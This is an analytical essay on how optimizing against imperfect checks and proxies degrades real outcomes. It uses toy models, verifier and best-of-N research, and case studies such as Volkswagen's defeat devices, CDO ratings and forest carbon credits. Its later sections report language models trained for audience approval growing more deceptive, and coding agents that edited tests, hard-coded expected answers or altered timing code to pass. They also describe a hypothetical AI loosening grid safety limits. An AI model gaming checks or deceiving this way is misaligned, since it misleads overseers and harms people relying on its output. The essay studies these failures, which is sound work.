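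- **Tennessee:** Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, studied 18 middle schools that used Khan Academy, an online learning program, with an AI tutor. The gains were small and similar to those from Khan Academy without the tutor, which students seldom used.
- **An American university:** Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, compared sections of the same courses taught by 30 instructors. Access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.

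These trials are good evidence that social results can be checked. A school could not have learned from the technology alone that one tutor would raise scores and another would lower grades. The trials produced answers within months, partly because two of the effects were large. By the rule of thumb, detecting an effect of 0.26 standard deviations takes about 240 students in each group, and detecting one of 0.37 takes about 120. Real trials need more because students in the same class share a teacher.

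Smaller differences would be much harder to detect. If the AI tutor in Tennessee added 0.03 standard deviations to the effect of Khan Academy alone, a trial would need nearly 18,000 students in each group to detect the difference. A gain of that size could still be worthwhile for a cheap tool that millions of students use.

Each trial is also narrow in scope. The Sierra Leone trial tested one tutor in teacher-led lessons, and the company that makes the tutor reported the result. The Tennessee result may be better evidence of whether students will open a tutor than of what they would learn from it. None of the three trials shows how the students will do at work ten years later, and test scores may predict that poorly. By the time a trial could measure it, the developer would have replaced the tutor many times.

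The comparison groups may not last that long either. A school can withhold its AI tutor from half its classes, but students in those classes can still use a chatbot at home. The trial then measures what the tutor adds to the AI that students already use. That helps a school decide whether to buy the tutor, but it doesn't show how AI as a whole has affected the students' education.

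## How search and delay wear down a set of checks

Developers who replace an AI tutor many times in ten years are also searching, because they learn from each trial which designs score well. Some of those designs will score well without teaching students much. Schools can add tests to catch them. Whether this keeps working depends on how many designs the developers try, whether the tests share the same mistakes, and how long a bad result takes to appear.

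### More search against more checks

In a toy model with invented numbers, a bad action passes any one check with probability 0.1, and the checks err independently, so it passes all of k checks with probability 0.1ᵏ. If an optimizer tries a million bad actions against four checks, on average 1,000,000 × 0.1⁴ = 100 will pass. If it tries a thousand times as many, 100,000 will pass. The measurer can bring the number back down to 100 by adding only three checks, because 1,000,000,000 × 0.1⁷ = 100.

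On these assumptions, the measurer wins easily. The extra checks also add little work. If the measurer stops at the first check an action fails, the average bad action takes about 1 + 0.1 + 0.01 + … = 1.11 checks, whether there are four checks or seven. But the extra checks reject more good actions. If each check wrongly rejects 5% of them, 81% pass four checks and 70% pass seven.

The result depends almost entirely on the checks failing independently. Suppose one bad action in 10,000 exploits a blind spot that all the checks share. For example, every check on a training course might rely on attendance records that the provider can falsify.

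| Bad actions tried | Checks | Pass by luck | Pass through the blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 billion | 4 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 billion | 7 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 1 billion | 10 | 0.1 | 100,000 |

To remove the actions in the last column, the measurer needs a different kind of check, such as visiting the classroom, because more checks of the same kind never remove them.

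Real checks do share mistakes. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) reports that a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, were accepted by at least six of eight AI judges. If each judge had independently accepted 30% of wrong answers, six or more would have accepted the same wrong answer only about 1% of the time.

Adding judges can make an accepted answer less trustworthy. In a hypothetical case, each judge has a 90% chance of accepting a right answer, a 70% chance of accepting a plausible wrong answer, and a 10% chance of accepting any other wrong answer. If half of all wrong answers are plausible, a single judge accepts 40% of wrong answers. A majority vote among a very large number of judges accepts every right answer, but also every plausible wrong one, which is 50% of wrong answers. If right and wrong answers are equally common, the share of accepted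 answers that are right falls from 69% to 67%. Voting lowers this share whenever it increases wrong acceptances by a larger factor than right ones. Iyengar found that AI judges met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

### Whether the optimizer prefers the bad actions

More search doesn't automatically lead to worse choices. Suppose a search tries equal numbers of good and bad actions, and the checks pass every good action but only one bad action in 10,000. A random pick from the actions that pass will be bad about once in 10,000 times, however many actions were tried.

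An optimizer that searches for the easiest action that passes the checks is more dangerous when bad actions are easier than good ones, because it then needs to find only one bad action that passes. If each bad action independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 10% after 1,000 tries, and after a million it is practically certain.

Even when the optimizer has no such preference, extra search soon stops helping. In another invented case, an AI model answers correctly 20% of the time, and a check accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Each try has a 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% chance of producing a right answer that the check accepts, and a 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% chance of producing a wrong answer that it accepts. By Iyengar's formula, picking at random among the accepted answers gives a right answer 66% of the time after ten tries. With unlimited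 tries, this rises only to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.08) ≈ 69%.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that repeated sampling can raise accuracy only up to a limit with any check that sometimes accepts wrong answers, because drawing more samples doesn't make the check more accurate. When accepted mistakes were penalized, the best number of tries was often below ten.

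### Keeping the highest score

Many optimizers don't choose at random. In best-of-N selection, they produce N candidates and keep the one with the highest score on a check. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, prove a simple formula for the case where scores and true quality follow a joint bell curve:

Expected true quality = ρ × expected top score

Here ρ is the correlation between score and quality, both measured in standard deviations above the average. The proof splits each candidate's quality into a part that the score predicts, which is ρ times the score, and a remainder unrelated to the score. Choosing the highest score raises the predicted part, but the remainder still averages zero.

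| Candidates (N) | Expected top score | Expected true quality if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 |

More search always improves quality in this model, but it also widens the gap between score and quality. A poor check wastes effort too, since at ρ = 0.5 the optimizer needs nearly 600 candidates to do as well as it would with a perfect check and ten candidates.

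Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call the widening gap between score and quality regressional Goodhart. Anyone who selects on an imperfect measure also selects for its errors, and no choice of measure avoids this. They distinguish it from extremal Goodhart, in which very high scores come from unusual cases where the old link between score and quality no longer holds. More search can then be harmful.

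Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out when that happens. As N grows, only the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer matter. If both groups' scores follow bell curves, wrong answers eventually win whenever their scores vary more, even if they score lower on average. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

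n* = exp[(difference in averages)² ÷ (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

Suppose right answers average 70 points with a standard deviation of 5, and wrong answers average 60. If the wrong answers have a standard deviation of 10, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one after about 7 candidates. With a standard deviation of 8 it takes about 260, and with 7 about 270,000. Someone who misjudged this spread by a few points could therefore be very wrong about how much search was safe.

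More search can help throughout, hurt throughout, help at first and hurt later, or hurt at first and help later. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes these four patterns. To find the turning point without knowing which answers are right, Yano and colleagues fit two bell curves to all the scores and assume that the curve with the higher average contains the right answers. This could fail badly if the wrong answers score higher on average.

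Another remedy is to give lower-scoring candidates some chance of being selected. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that, in models that control robots, picking the highest-scoring of N candidate actions increasingly favored actions with overoptimistic scores as N grew. The remedy helped only modestly.

### Refitting a check on true results

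Reddy M and Karmakar also tested what happens when a check learns from its mistakes. In their smallest experiment, the goal was to reproduce a hidden program made of four steps, such as "add 1" or "square". A candidate program's true quality was the share of eight test cases it got right, which a computer could measure exactly by running it. The learned check was trained on 1,000 random programs with known results. It predicted a program's quality from the steps it contained, without running it.

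With a single candidate, average quality was 0.08. When the researchers kept the best of 2,048 candidates, quality reached 0.83. When they instead kept the candidate that the learned check scored highest, quality peaked at around 512 candidates and fell to 0.10 at 2,048, although the highest score kept rising.

The collapse did not recur in a larger experiment with about 10 billion possible programs. With a similarly simple check, quality leveled off, at 0.19 with 256 candidates and 0.18 with 4,096. A stronger check kept finding better programs up to 4,096 candidates, but the quality of its choices fell from 94% to 59% of what running every candidate would have achieved. The experiments show that a fixed check misses more of the achievable quality as the search grows, but they do not show that every fixed check eventually fails.

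Refitting helped in both settings. In the smaller one, the researchers ran the 32 candidates the check scored highest in each batch of 512, added the true results to the training data and refitted the check. After ten rounds, the quality of its top-scoring candidate had risen from 0.15 to 0.31, while a fixed check's had fallen to 0.13. In the larger setting, the researchers also built an optimizer that moved to untested kinds of programs after every refit. A fixed check overrated the optimizer's programs by 0.26, but a refitted check overrated them by only 0.04.

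They then trained a small language model to write Python, using four different sources of reward:

| Source of reward | Final score | Final true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed learned check | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| Check refitted on an AI judge's ratings | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Check refitted on real test results for 10% of programs | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Real test results for every program | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The fixed check gave the highest score but the worst programs. Using real results for one program in ten recovered most of the loss. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) similarly found, in small simulations, that rising rewards could hide falling correctness. The simulations also showed that auditing a larger share of the possible exploits left fewer in use.

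These are small experiments. The Python comparison has results from only one training run for each source of reward, on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Some of the researchers' predictions also failed. They expected the refitted check's errors on tested programs to show when the fixed check was overrating programs most, but the two were almost unrelated.

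Social outcomes probably couldn't supply labels as clean as these. By the earlier calculation, a trial needs 12,800 people to reliably detect a $1,500 gain in earnings. It would supply one label after ten years, with a standard error of over $500. Collecting 150 such labels would take nearly two million people.

The run with the AI judge is more encouraging, because refitting the check on the judge's ratings worked far better than leaving it alone, even though the ratings were wrong by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reviews of finished courses or two-year employment figures might help a city in the same way. But a model can exploit errors in imperfect labels, and the one trained with the judge's help did drift toward unusually short, poor programs. Social results seem most likely to be useful for refitting when they arrive quickly and the effects are large, as in some trials of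 AI tutors.

### Exploits that nobody has fixed yet

Refitting corrects only mistakes that somebody has found. A second toy model shows why slow harm matters so much. Call a way of passing the checks without achieving the goal an exploit. In the long run, the average number of unfixed exploits in circulation is:

Unfixed exploits = discovery rate × (time for harm to show + time to respond)

The number of unfixed exploits equals the number discovered each year multiplied by how many years each one goes unfixed. The same rule gives the number of people in a shop from how many arrive each hour and how long they stay. If optimizers discover two exploits a year, the harm takes five years to show, and the measurer takes another year to respond, there will be 2 × (5 + 1) = 12 unfixed exploits.

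| Change | Unfixed exploits |
|---|---|
| None | 2 × (5 + 1) = 12 |
| The measurer responds ten times faster | 2 × (5 + 0.1) = 10.2 |
| Harm shows ten times sooner | 2 × (0.5 + 1) = 3 |
| Optimizers discover exploits ten times faster | 20 × (5 + 1) = 120 |

If optimizers find 20 exploits a year, 100 will be in circulation even if the measurer fixes every problem as soon as it appears. This limits how much the logarithmic relationship in the first model helps. Three more checks may offset a thousandfold increase in search, but only if someone knows what to check for.

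The measurer does better by finding exploits before they do visible harm. Suppose inspectors notice half of them immediately, and each still takes a year to fix. If the other half last six years, the average exploit lasts 3.5 years, which leaves seven in circulation. That is a bigger improvement than responding to every exploit ten times faster.

The number of exploits is only a rough guide to harm, because an exploit used by one firm may matter much less than one that spreads to thousands. Optimizers may also run out of easy exploits, or one reform may close several. In the model, delay multiplies the effect of faster discovery, but the discovery rate itself has to be estimated from evidence.

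### Asking the same records too many questions

Because new long-term results are slow to arrive, a city will be tempted to keep reusing the ones it has. Statisticians have shown that reusing results works much less well when each question depends on the answers to earlier ones.

Suppose an AI system has records of 1,000 trainees, half of whom succeeded. Each record also contains 1,000 facts unrelated to success, each as random as a coin toss. The system measures how often each fact matches success. The true rate is 50%, and nearly all the measured rates will fall within about six percentage points of it, so no single estimate is badly wrong.

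The system then combines the facts. It notes whether each fact went with success or failure in the records, and predicts success for a trainee when most of their facts went with success. This rule is right about 79% of the time on the old records but only half the time on new trainees, because the thousand small correlations it learned were due to chance. Checking the combined rule against the old records gave a misleading result because the system had built the rule from earlier answers about the same people.

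If an analyst fixes all the questions in advance, the number of records needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, so squaring the number of questions doubles the records needed. But if later questions depend on earlier answers and the analyst sees plain averages, the records needed can grow in proportion to the number of questions. According to *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017), reusing all the data is then no better in the worst case than giving each question its own fresh part of the data.

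Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) showed in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* that adding a little random noise to every answer gets around part of this limit. The noise hides the quirks of individual records while leaving real patterns visible. The number of questions that n records can support then grows roughly with n², so ten times as many records support about a hundred times as many questions.

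In *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, Steinke and Ullman (2014) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no computationally efficient method can do much better in general. This tightened a limit of about n³ from *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (2014). Methods that need impractical amounts of computing can answer exponentially more questions.

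The number of rounds of questions also matters. Dwork and colleagues give an efficient method in which the number of records needed grows in proportion to the number of times the analyst adapts to earlier answers, but only with the logarithm of the number of questions. A city could therefore answer planners' questions in one large batch a year instead of letting an AI system query the records all day. It could also keep some records secret for a final test, as the competition company Kaggle does. Kaggle competitors often score worse on the final test than on the earlier one, where they have repeatedly tried to raise their scores.

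These theorems describe the worst case, and an ordinary analyst may do far less damage. They also cover only errors from a limited sample, not errors from using 2016 records to describe the job market of 2036.

### What a proxy leaves out

Records can't reveal the harm from a proxy if they omit the same things the proxy does. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the site's true value is the sum of the four. Limited attention and space force trade-offs, which the researchers represent by capping the sum of the squares of the four values at 100.

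The designers can measure revenue and engagement quality most easily, so they tell an AI system to maximize the sum of those two. With invented starting values, and with zero as the lowest possible value for each attribute, the site might develop like this:

| | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
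| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy keeps rising, but true value rises at first and then falls below where it started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its minimum. Otherwise the system could lower a missing attribute a little further to raise one that the proxy includes.

They also prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large if two conditions hold. The first, compactness, roughly means that any large enough change to the world is either impossible or undesirable. The second is that a missing attribute can fall low enough.

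The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong to explain when proxies fail. It is too weak because a minimum value for the attributes the proxy leaves out may prevent any net loss. If the website had started with all four values at 3, its total would have risen from 12 to 14.1. Compactness is also too strong because it excludes any measure of value with a limit on how bad things can get, and proxies can do harm even if such a limit exists.

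Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance instead. It holds when some attribute missing from the proxy is above its minimum today and matters so much that every possible world with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Pushing the proxy to its limit must then leave people worse off than they are now. The website satisfies this condition if it starts at its best point, because no arrangement with well-being at zero has a total above 17.3. The condition is easier to believe than compactness, but it still describes only where optimization ends up, and the theory doesn't cover how soon it gets there.

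Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can avoid the loss by updating the proxy at each step to include the attributes that would add the most value for the resources used. On the website, those are revenue and engagement quality at the start. Once all four attributes reach 5, each is equally worth improving and people should stop.

This guarantees improvement until that point if the optimizer wastes nothing and changes the world much more slowly than people react. If the optimizer can destroy a great deal of an attribute missing from the proxy for a tiny gain in the proxy, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. If people can also hold every attribute outside the current proxy constant, repeatedly updating the proxy leads to the best possible state.

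Neth objects that this remedy assumes the original problem is already solved. To choose the right attributes at each step, people must know how much each one currently contributes to true value, and they use proxies because they can't measure that. This is a strong objection to the guarantee, but people may still be able to improve a proxy without knowing enough to choose the best one.

A less demanding rule is to stop when things get worse, but even that can fail when information is delayed. Suppose revenue and engagement quality on the website each rise by 0.5 a year, and people learn the site's true value five years late. The true value peaks at 20 in year 8. By year 12 it has fallen back to 16, where it started, but people are looking at the figure for year 7, which is 19.9 and still rising. Once the figures show a decline, people must still rule out other causes, as Neth notes.

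*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) applies similar reasoning to far more capable AI systems. In its example, an AI system maintains the software for a power grid and has the goal of reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the system loosens the safety limits that trigger them, which makes a catastrophic blackout more likely. Anyone who noticed this could forbid it, but there are too many such failures to list in advance. The paper proves that for a fixed goal to be safe in the hands of a sufficiently capable system, it would have to contain a prohibitive amount of information about what people want. The proof assumes that such a system can reach a huge range of outcomes, most of them far worse than the present.

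They conclude that people who give an AI system a fixed goal about outcomes have to limit what it can do, and that the right limit would both produce good results and prevent disaster. On the website, a system that could not push revenue or engagement quality above 5 would stop at the best point, but the designers would have to know where that point was to set the limit.

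## What happened when industries and AI systems were optimized against tests

Toy models can't show how quickly real optimizers find exploits or how long those exploits last. Better evidence comes from cases where companies or AI systems passed a test without delivering what the test was for, and somebody later found out. Diesel cars, credit ratings, forest carbon credits and AI-written advertising are useful to compare because outcomes were much easier to measure in some than in others.

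### Volkswagen's diesel cars

American regulators wanted diesel cars in everyday driving to emit little nitrogen oxide (NOx), a pollutant that harms health. They measured NOx in a laboratory, where each car ran on rollers and followed a published schedule of speeds. The limit was about 0.04 grams per kilometer.

Volkswagen's engineers began designing a new diesel engine for the American market in 2006. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, they realized that they could not meet the U.S. limit on NOx emissions and still build a car that enough customers wanted, so they wrote software that recognized the published schedule of the emissions test. The car ran its emissions controls fully during a test, but on the road it cut them back and emitted up to 40 times as much NOx as the law allowed. In 2014 the engineers improved the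 software by having it use the steering wheel's angle to help recognize a test.

Regulators already knew about this kind of exploit. *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016) recounts that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sued Volkswagen in 1974 over "defeat devices" in its 1973 models, and that the company settled for $120,000. Volkswagen nevertheless put the new software in about 590,000 American cars from model years 2009 to 2016.

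The researchers who exposed the fraud found it by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, knew that diesel cars in Europe emitted far more on the road than in the laboratory. It hoped to show European lawmakers that low emissions were feasible, and expected cars sold under the stricter American limit to prove it. It hired a team at West Virginia University, which fitted portable measuring equipment to three cars in 2013 and drove them around California.

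*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) compared three diesel cars' emissions of nitrogen oxides in the laboratory and on the road. Two Volkswagens passed easily in the laboratory, emitting 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometer, but on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, stayed at or below the limit on the road except on a hilly route. One route included some of the Los Angeles streets on which engineers had based the laboratory driving schedule in the 1970s, so unusual roads could not explain the difference.

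The team presented its results in March 2014. Volkswagen then spent about 18 months offering regulators innocent technical explanations, while California's regulator ran its own tests and asked increasingly specific questions. Volkswagen's engineers admitted the truth on 3 September 2015.

The university received about $69,000 for the study, or 12 cents for each car with the software. Volkswagen's American penalties and settlements came to $20 billion ($4.3 billion + $14.7 billion + $1 billion), nearly 300,000 times as much. Exposing the fraud also took California's laboratory and a year and a half of regulators' time, but the check still cost very little compared with the size of the fraud it revealed.

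The EPA began screening for defeat devices in September 2015, according to its *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Volkswagen also agreed to test its cars with the same type of portable equipment that had exposed its cheating. In 2017, Europe introduced a road test that a working group had been preparing since before the scandal. Road tests take longer than laboratory tests. ICCT (2014) reported more than 140 hours of driving for 15 diesel cars, or about nine hours per car. But software cannot pass a road test just by recognizing one fixed schedule. Carder and colleagues also suggested surprise schedules, which would be even harder to recognize.

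### Securities built to fit the rating model

In the years before 2008, banks bundled mortgages and other loans and sold the income from them in layers, called tranches. When borrowers default, the lowest tranche takes the losses first. The top tranche loses money only after losses have wiped out everything below it. To judge how likely they were to be repaid, investors relied on grades from agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P). The agencies used statistical models to help decide which tranches deserved AAA, the highest grade.

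The issuers of these securities could use the same models to design them. Suppose a bank bundles 100 mortgages, each with a 10% chance of default, and a defaulted mortgage pays nothing. The agency's model assumes that mortgages default independently, and the agency rates a tranche AAA if the model gives it less than a 0.1% chance of a loss. If the lower tranches can absorb 19 defaults, the top tranche has a 0.2% chance of a loss under the model and doesn't get the AAA rating. If they can absorb 20, the chance falls to 0.08% and it does. An issuer with the model will choose 20, because every mortgage added to the lower tranches leaves less to sell as AAA.

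Now suppose the independence assumption is wrong. In one case out of ten, a housing slump raises every mortgage's chance of default to 40%, and otherwise the chance is 6.7%. The average is still 10%. But in a slump about 40 mortgages default, so the top tranche almost certainly loses money, and its overall chance of a loss is about 10% instead of 0.08%. An issuer that had never seen the model might have left a larger safety margin by accident.

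The most detailed evidence about how issuers built such products concerns corporate loans, not mortgages. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The Alchemy of CDO Credit Ratings*, studied 3,912 tranches backed by such loans. Drawing on that work, *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) argues that any mistake in an agency's model was repeated across many products, because the products were so alike and issuers had designed them with the agencies' models. It gives anecdotal evidence that one such mistake was the one in the example, failing to allow for many borrowers defaulting together when the economy weakens.

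A second agency's rating was not a dependable safeguard. More than 80% of the tranches that *Credit Rating Crisis* examined had ratings from two or three agencies, and those rated only by S&P were more likely to be downgraded later. That suggests some issuers shopped around for the most generous grade. But *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that among AAA tranches of collateralized debt obligations, a type of layered security, those rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one. It also found that agencies raised their grades above their own models' results when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. The two papers' findings are not directly comparable, because they cover different sets of products and a downgrade is not the same as a default. Both are consistent with agencies competing for issuers' business, which could lead two agencies to make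 the same mistake.

S&P gave an early warning in December 2005, when it updated its criteria and announced that it might downgrade 35 tranches from 18 deals. NBER's *The Credit Rating Crisis* notes that 14 of those deals had ratings only from S&P. The larger problem with the ratings became visible through investors' losses. According to Griffin and Tang, CDOs began losing money heavily in mid-2007, and agencies downgraded huge numbers of AAA tranches in 2008 and 2009.

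Congress tightened supervision of the credit rating agencies in 2010, but issuers still generally choose and pay the agencies that rate their products. Better models can account for a slump in which many borrowers default together, but it will be hard to tell whether they do so correctly until the next severe slump.

### Credits for forests that might have been cleared

A forest carbon credit is supposed to represent one metric ton of carbon dioxide that stayed out of the atmosphere because somebody protected a forest. Companies buy credits to offset their emissions. The projects that sell them belong to a scheme called REDD+, short for reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation. Satellites can show how much forest a project lost, but the number of credits also depends on how much would have been lost without protection.

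Under the original rules, project developers predicted that second number, the baseline, from past deforestation in a reference area. Suppose a developer predicts that a forest would lose 1,000 hectares a year without the project, and satellites then show a loss of 200. The developer claims to have saved 800 hectares a year. If the forest would have lost only 280 hectares without the project, the project saved 80, and the claim is ten times the true figure even though the satellite reading is accurate.

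Developers had considerable freedom in choosing the reference area and the prediction method. In *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*, Swinfield, Williams and colleagues (2026) examined 17 projects with published maps of their reference areas. The reference areas were generally easier to reach than the projects and started with less forest. Both traits are associated with faster clearing. For one project in Peru, the reference area was an average of 13.8 hours' travel from healthcare, used as a proxy for remoteness, while the project was 25.5 hours away. For most projects, another approved method, or the same one with different settings, could have produced a more believable baseline.

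Some developers may have exaggerated on purpose to sell more credits. But West, Wunder and colleagues (2023) also suggest innocent explanations in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*. Developers may have relied on alarming past trends that no longer applied, and the rules usually fixed a baseline for ten years. Even honest developers had little reason to look for mistakes that increased their profits.

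West and colleagues compared each project with a synthetic control, a weighted combination of unprotected areas with a similar history of deforestation. The final version appeared in *Science* in August 2023. Mongabay's *REDD projects falling far short of claimed carbon cuts, study finds* (2023) reports that 18 projects expected to generate 89 million credits, only 6.1% of which represented additional emissions reductions. Projects that had not significantly reduced deforestation accounted for 68% of the credits.

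Verra, the organization that certified the projects, rejected the method. So did Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023) in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*. Several of them worked for a company that maps forests, and one sat on a Verra advisory group. They pointed to a rainforest project in the Democratic Republic of the Congo whose comparison areas were mostly savanna. They also found that removing one step in the selection of comparison areas reversed the result for seven project areas. By their account, correcting two calculation errors would raise the share of reductions that were real from 6.1% to 9.8%.

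Their most interesting objection concerns the satellite map. If it detects only some of the clearing and wrongly flags some intact forest, it shrinks the difference between two areas of equal size:

Apparent difference = true difference × (detection rate − false alarm rate)

An earlier study implied a detection rate of 19% and a false alarm rate of 8% in dry parts of Africa. At those rates, a project that really saved 1,000 hectares would appear to have saved 1,000 × (0.19 − 0.08) = 110 hectares. For wet tropical forest, the map's makers give rates of 83% and 0.2%, so the project would appear to have saved 828 hectares.

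Swinfield and colleagues tested a version of this objection. In 36 project areas, a different public map showed a median forest loss of 0.26% a year, while the developers' own maps showed 0.17%, so the public map was not missing deforestation that the developers had found. They could not make the same comparison in the reference areas because project documents did not report deforestation there.

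Later assessments covered more projects and used different methods. *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* combined three studies. In October 2025 *Science* published a new analysis, which the German biodiversity research center iDiv summarized. Swinfield and colleagues combined six evaluations in April 2026, and Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues published *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects* a month later.

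| Assessment | Projects | Share of the claim that was real |
|---|---|---|
| West and colleagues, as published | 18 | 6.1% |
| The same, after Mitchard and colleagues' corrections | 18 | 9.8% |
| *Systematic assessment* | 48 | 24.7% |
| October 2025 analysis, reported by iDiv | 48 | 13.2% |
| Swinfield and colleagues | 44 | 9% |
| Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues | 23 | 26% |

The figures are not fully comparable, because some concern credits and others hectares, and a few very large projects lower the totals. Swinfield and colleagues found that projects had claimed 10.7 times too much overall, but about four times too much without the nine largest issuers. The six assessments also share some projects, data and authors, so they are not independent confirmations.

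Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues asked whether an unmeasured local threat, such as a dispute over land ownership, could explain the gap. If such a threat were linked to both deforestation and the choice of project sites as strongly as remoteness, the most influential factor they could measure, 13 of the 23 projects would still have saved less forest than they claimed. If it were three times as strong, six would. An unmeasured threat could therefore explain the gap for some projects, but probably not for the whole group.

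At least some of the projects reduced deforestation. Of the 44 that Swinfield and colleagues reviewed, 36 had less deforestation than their comparison areas, though the difference was statistically significant in only 12.

Certifiers have revised the rules for 17 years with uneven results, according to *Embracing imperfection*. Third World Network reports that in November 2023 Verra published a method under which it manages how baselines are set. Data providers with no direct stake in the number of credits now do the analysis, and developers no longer choose their own reference areas. Swinfield and colleagues welcome this but warn that the new baselines are still predictions of future deforestation based on the past. In places without any project, actual deforestation has differed from such predictions by as much as 100%. Regions may also be more willing to join when they expect deforestation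 to fall anyway.

They would prefer to issue credits only after comparing a project with similar forests over the same years. That would leave far fewer credits to sell, so each would have to cost more. West and colleagues also point out that somebody could exploit this method by deliberately damaging the comparison areas.

### Language models rewarded for winning an audience

Companies want AI-written advertisements that sell, and the public wants them to be true. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when AI models are rewarded only for selling. They trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Another AI model, GPT-4o mini, played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who chose between pairs of messages.

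In the simpler of two training methods, the model learned to imitate the messages that most of the audience preferred. In the other, called text feedback, it also learned to predict what each audience member thought of both messages. El and Zou then had GPT-4o compare the messages with the original product descriptions, biographies and articles to look for false or misleading claims. These are the results for text feedback:

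| Task and model | Gain in win rate (percentage points) | Misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

A gain of 5.9 points means the audience chose the trained model's message over the untrained model's 55.9% of the time. Deception rose in five of the six rows, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. Another changed a death toll from "at least 78" to 80.

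Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. Llama's misleading sales pitches rose from 2.3% to 2.6%, or from about 23 to 27 out of 1,024. When El and Zou repeated the check, GPT-4o's count for the untrained model ranged from 18 to 26, so that rise could easily be noise. The clearest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, from about 17 misleading posts to 49. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training methods. With the method that gave the 6.3-point gain, deception rose by 5.7%.

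The result also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described audience members by age, income and education instead of personality, misleading sales pitches and populist campaign language still became more common, but false claims in campaign statements did not change on average. Competition for approval can therefore produce deception as a side effect, though this experiment doesn't show that it always will.

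El and Zou also had people compare pairs of Llama's product descriptions. They preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, which is close to the simulated result and suggests that the persuasion works on humans. But these people never received the product. In a real market, a buyer whose silicone case turned out to be plastic could return it, write a bad review or avoid the seller. Political opponents and journalists could correct a false claim. The simulation leaves out these responses, so it can't show how long the deceptive messages would keep working.

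The researchers exposed the deception almost immediately because they had the original documents and could use an AI model to compare every message with them. People agreed with most of the model's judgments in a sample of 100. A platform could run the same check on product listings at little cost. It would catch a made-up claim about what a product is made of, but not a truthful, persuasive pitch for something the buyer doesn't need.

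When the researchers tried to train an OpenAI model through the company's service, the service rejected the job because it involved elections. They found no comparable safeguard against training a model to sell products or attract attention.

### AI systems that pass tests without doing the task

AI coding agents have also passed tests without solving the problem, as evaluators repeatedly found in 2025 and 2026. Some agents edited the tests, some wrote programs that recognized the test inputs and returned the expected answers, and some altered the code that timed their programs. Telling an agent not to cheat often reduced this behavior but did not reliably stop it.

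Evaluators usually discover such tricks by reading a record of the agent's actions or by running tests it has not seen. Farquhar and colleagues ran such tests in their MONA experiment and found that the programs got worse as their score rose. A program that only recognizes the original inputs fails a new test within seconds, so this kind of gaming can be caught far sooner than Volkswagen's was.

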